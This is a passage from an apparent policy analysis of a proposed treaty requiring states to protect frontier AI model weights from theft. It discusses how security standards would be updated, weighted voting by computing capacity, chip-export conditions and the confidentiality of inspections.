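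A fixed threshold for covered models would go out of date as well. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model trained in 2031 with about 4 × 10^24 operations could match one trained in 2028 with 10^26. If the treaty covered only models above 10^26 operations, the newer model would fall outside it, and its home state would have no duty to protect the weights, even if the security standard was up to date.

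With a dynamic reference, the 2029 edition would bind every party on the day of publication. Few legislatures could change the law that quickly, so most parties would have to let a regulator adopt new editions directly. If a later edition dropped the two-person rule to save developers money, the treaty would no longer require that rule. Some governments would refuse these terms, as the United States did when ICAO made future changes to its dangerous goods instructions binding.

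Tacit acceptance would give governments time to object, but shipping's usual 18 months is long for a standard that changes every year. The January 2029 edition would become binding in July 2030, six months after the 2030 edition came out, and would stay binding until July 2031, six months after the 2031 edition. The binding text would always be one or two editions behind the latest. A six-month period would keep it within one edition.

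Even six months is too slow if someone discovers an attack that works against every developer. The 30-day emergency power in the draft by Scher and colleagues does not cover security measures, but a treaty on weights could adapt it. The technical body could order a temporary fix, which would lapse unless the parties approved it.

Negotiators could also reduce the number of changes that need approval by writing into the treaty which attackers a developer must be able to stop, such as criminal groups and dishonest employees. The institute could then revise the recommended methods each year without changing that goal. Governments would go through the full procedure only to raise or lower the goal.

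### Who could block an update?

The leading AI states would probably want extra influence over these updates, and Trager and colleagues note that such states may not take part without it. They mention weighted votes, permanent seats and decisions by consensus, which in practice tends to favour powerful states. Shipping treaties count objections partly by merchant tonnage, and the nearest equivalent in AI is computing capacity.

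The numbers in this example are invented. The treaty has 40 parties. State A has 45 per cent of their total computing capacity, State B 20 per cent, State C 10 per cent and State D 5 per cent. The other 36 share the remaining 20 per cent equally. The table shows what happens to an update under different rules. "In force" means in force for the parties that did not object.

| An update fails if the objectors are | A objects | A and D object | A and B object | 14 small states object |
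|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than a third of the parties, or have at least half the capacity (the shipping rule) | In force | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| More than a third of the parties | In force | In force | In force | Blocked |
| States with at least half the capacity | In force | Blocked | Blocked | In force |
| More than a third of the parties, or have at least two-thirds of the capacity | In force | In force | In force | Blocked |
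| More than a third of the parties, or have at least half the capacity when no state counts for more than 15 points | In force | In force | In force | Blocked |

Under the shipping rule, State A can block any update with the help of any one of the other three large states. Even State D is enough, because States A and D together have exactly half the capacity. If State A built enough data centres to reach 50 per cent, it could block every update alone, without any change to the treaty.

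The 14 small states have less than 8 per cent of the capacity, but they can block an update under any rule that counts the number of parties. Some of them might object for reasons unrelated to security, for instance to win better access to AI. Counting only capacity would remove their power to block updates and leave State A as strong as before.

The cap in the last row limits how many percentage points each state contributes. States A and B count for 15 points each, State C for 10, State D for 5 and the small states together for 20, for a total of 65. Blocking an update would take at least 32.5 points. States A and B have only 30 between them, so they would need State C, State D or several of the small states to join them.

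Even without a veto, states that object to an update could opt out of it. If the update entered into force over the objections of States A and B, it would apply to 38 countries with 35 per cent of the capacity, and thieves could concentrate on developers in the other two. The treaty could remove the right to opt out, but the largest states would then have much less reason to join. The choice of weighting therefore mainly affects whether the remaining parties can go ahead without the objectors.

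Computing capacity is also harder to count than tonnage. A ship has one flag, but a data centre may stand in one country, belong to a company from another and serve customers in a third. If the treaty counted chips by location, a state could gain votes by attracting foreign data centres. The parties would also need a reliable register. Scher and colleagues propose that states declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and update the list at least every 90 days.

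### Chips as a condition

An AI treaty would need something like the pressure that foreign ports put on shipping. The most likely source of that pressure is the supply of advanced chips, since exporters could attach security conditions to chips as they do to nuclear fuel.

Only a few companies control the supply of AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce those processors. AI chips typically last only a few years, so buyers have to keep replacing them. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, chip sales between parties would be approved by default and sales to anyone else would be refused by default. Trager and colleagues would likewise let states make certification a condition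 for exports.

The United States briefly tied chip exports to security requirements. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which let companies get general permission to equip large data centres abroad if they met conditions on computer, physical and staff security. The framework also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of its requirements, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

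The security conditions applied to companies, so a foreign government would not have breached international law if a data centre on its territory ignored them. But the White House said governments could double their countries' chip quotas by signing technology security arrangements with the United States. Such an arrangement could have created a duty between states, but only if both governments meant it to be binding.

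Other American chip controls depend on where the chips go and who uses them. When the Commerce Department announced the withdrawal in May 2025, it also warned that exporters may need a licence if they know that a buyer will use advanced chips to train AI models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction on behalf of companies from China or certain other countries. Officials could attach security conditions to a particular licence, but this would not require every buyer to meet a published standard.

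A supplier would need an agreement between governments to bind another state. The buyer's government might promise that anyone who stores model weights on the supplied chips will protect them at a level "at least comparable" to a named edition of the standard. The supplier could inspect the data centres and stop future deliveries if security fell short. The agreement would be harder to drop than the 2025 rule, which one department could withdraw on its own.

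Supply conditions have the same gaps in AI as in the nuclear trade. They would not oblige the United States to secure its own developers, and they would have less effect on China as its chip industry grows. To stop buyers from turning to a more lenient supplier, Trager and colleagues suggest that AI exporters could adopt a practice of export control groups, whose members agree not to approve a sale another member has refused.

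Importing countries could also apply pressure by refusing AI services from countries that do not protect model weights, although software is harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. They would have to justify such a ban under trade law, possibly by invoking the WTO's security exceptions.

### Why involve states without leading developers?

Few states host the leading AI developers, so those states could make a smaller agreement among themselves instead of a worldwide treaty. Trager and colleagues accept that a group of aligned countries could move faster and share information more freely. But other governments would be less likely to regard the group's standards as legitimate or to follow them. States could also combine the two approaches, with a small group applying strict standards to itself and a larger treaty setting a minimum for everyone.

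Other states still matter because they may host data centres, buy chips or later become home to a leading developer. Many could meet their duties cheaply. Under the scheme by Trager and colleagues, a state without enough experts could ask the international organisation to monitor firms for it, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

Governments would probably want something in return for accepting binding rules. Stauffacher cites a UN finding that 118 countries belong to none of the major international AI initiatives, and argues that most nations will reject binding rules on extreme risks unless they also get access to the technology. Nuclear-armed states made a similar promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many developing countries believe those states did not keep it.

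The access Stauffacher has in mind depends heavily on models with open weights, which anyone can download. Such releases are hard to reconcile with a duty to prevent theft. If one company must guard its model with two-person controls while another gives away an equally dangerous one, the controls achieve little. The treaty would have to specify which models are too dangerous to release and offer other countries supervised use of them instead.

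### Secrets and rivals

Publishing a detailed security standard could help attackers by showing them what defences to expect. Developers could still keep each site's arrangements secret, as ports do with their security plans.

Some requirements might reveal too much even in general terms, such as a weakness that developers had not yet fixed. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without giving the technical reasons, much as governments share intelligence with the IAEA without naming their sources. They admit that other states may find this less persuasive. If the parties put such requirements in a confidential annex, they should keep it short, because every developer that had to follow the requirements would need to see it, and so would any government deciding whether to join.

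Inspection is a bigger problem because an inspector who learns how a developer protects its weights also learns where the protection is weak, and may pick up research secrets. Trager and colleagues propose that national regulators inspect their own companies while the international organisation checks the regulators. This keeps foreign inspectors out of the most sensitive buildings, but it relies on governments to report honestly on companies they may want to favour. Aviation audits, which also examine governments, have found that many states lack effective checks on their own security.

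Scholefield and colleagues favour private auditors partly because earlier research suggested that security audits are less likely than tests of the models to involve sensitive information. That seems doubtful here, because a report on how someone could steal a model's weights would help anyone trying to steal them. Private firms could still do the work, but they would need vetted staff and strict limits on what they could take away.

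Scher and colleagues would give foreign inspectors the most access. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve medium-sized training runs in person, though they could not remove data or storage devices. At sensitive sites, automated checks could replace some visits. If a violation were suspected elsewhere, the country would have to admit an inspection team within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory. The technical body would also share everything it learned with the United States and China, and a developer in a third country might reasonably object to that.

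A treaty limited to weight security could work with less access, because inspectors would not need to see the weights. They could measure the capacity of the outgoing connection, check who had approved each access and watch a hired team try to steal a dummy file of the same size. The full results could stay with the home state, while other parties learned only whether the site had passed. For information that had to leave the country, Trager and colleagues point to the IAEA's rules for handling intelligence, which include confidentiality agreements, access for only a few staff and penalties for leaks. They expect leading states would still withhold some things.

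The United States and China may not trust a common standards body, however carefully it handles secrets. Trager and colleagues observe that the great powers have had broadly similar interests in aviation and atomic energy, but that their interests diverge more in AI. Each government might suspect the other of recommending a defence that its own hackers know how to defeat. The wording "at least as effective as" would help, since neither would have to install the other's preferred technology. Each could also run its own assessments alongside the common body's, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does.

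The two governments may not want the same level of security, because each might like to steal the other's models. But they share an interest in keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. RAND's level 3, which is designed to stop criminals and insiders, would therefore be easier to agree on than level 5, which is designed to stop the most capable states. Neither government would have to give up spying on the other to sign a treaty at level 3, though developers would remain exposed to foreign intelligence services.
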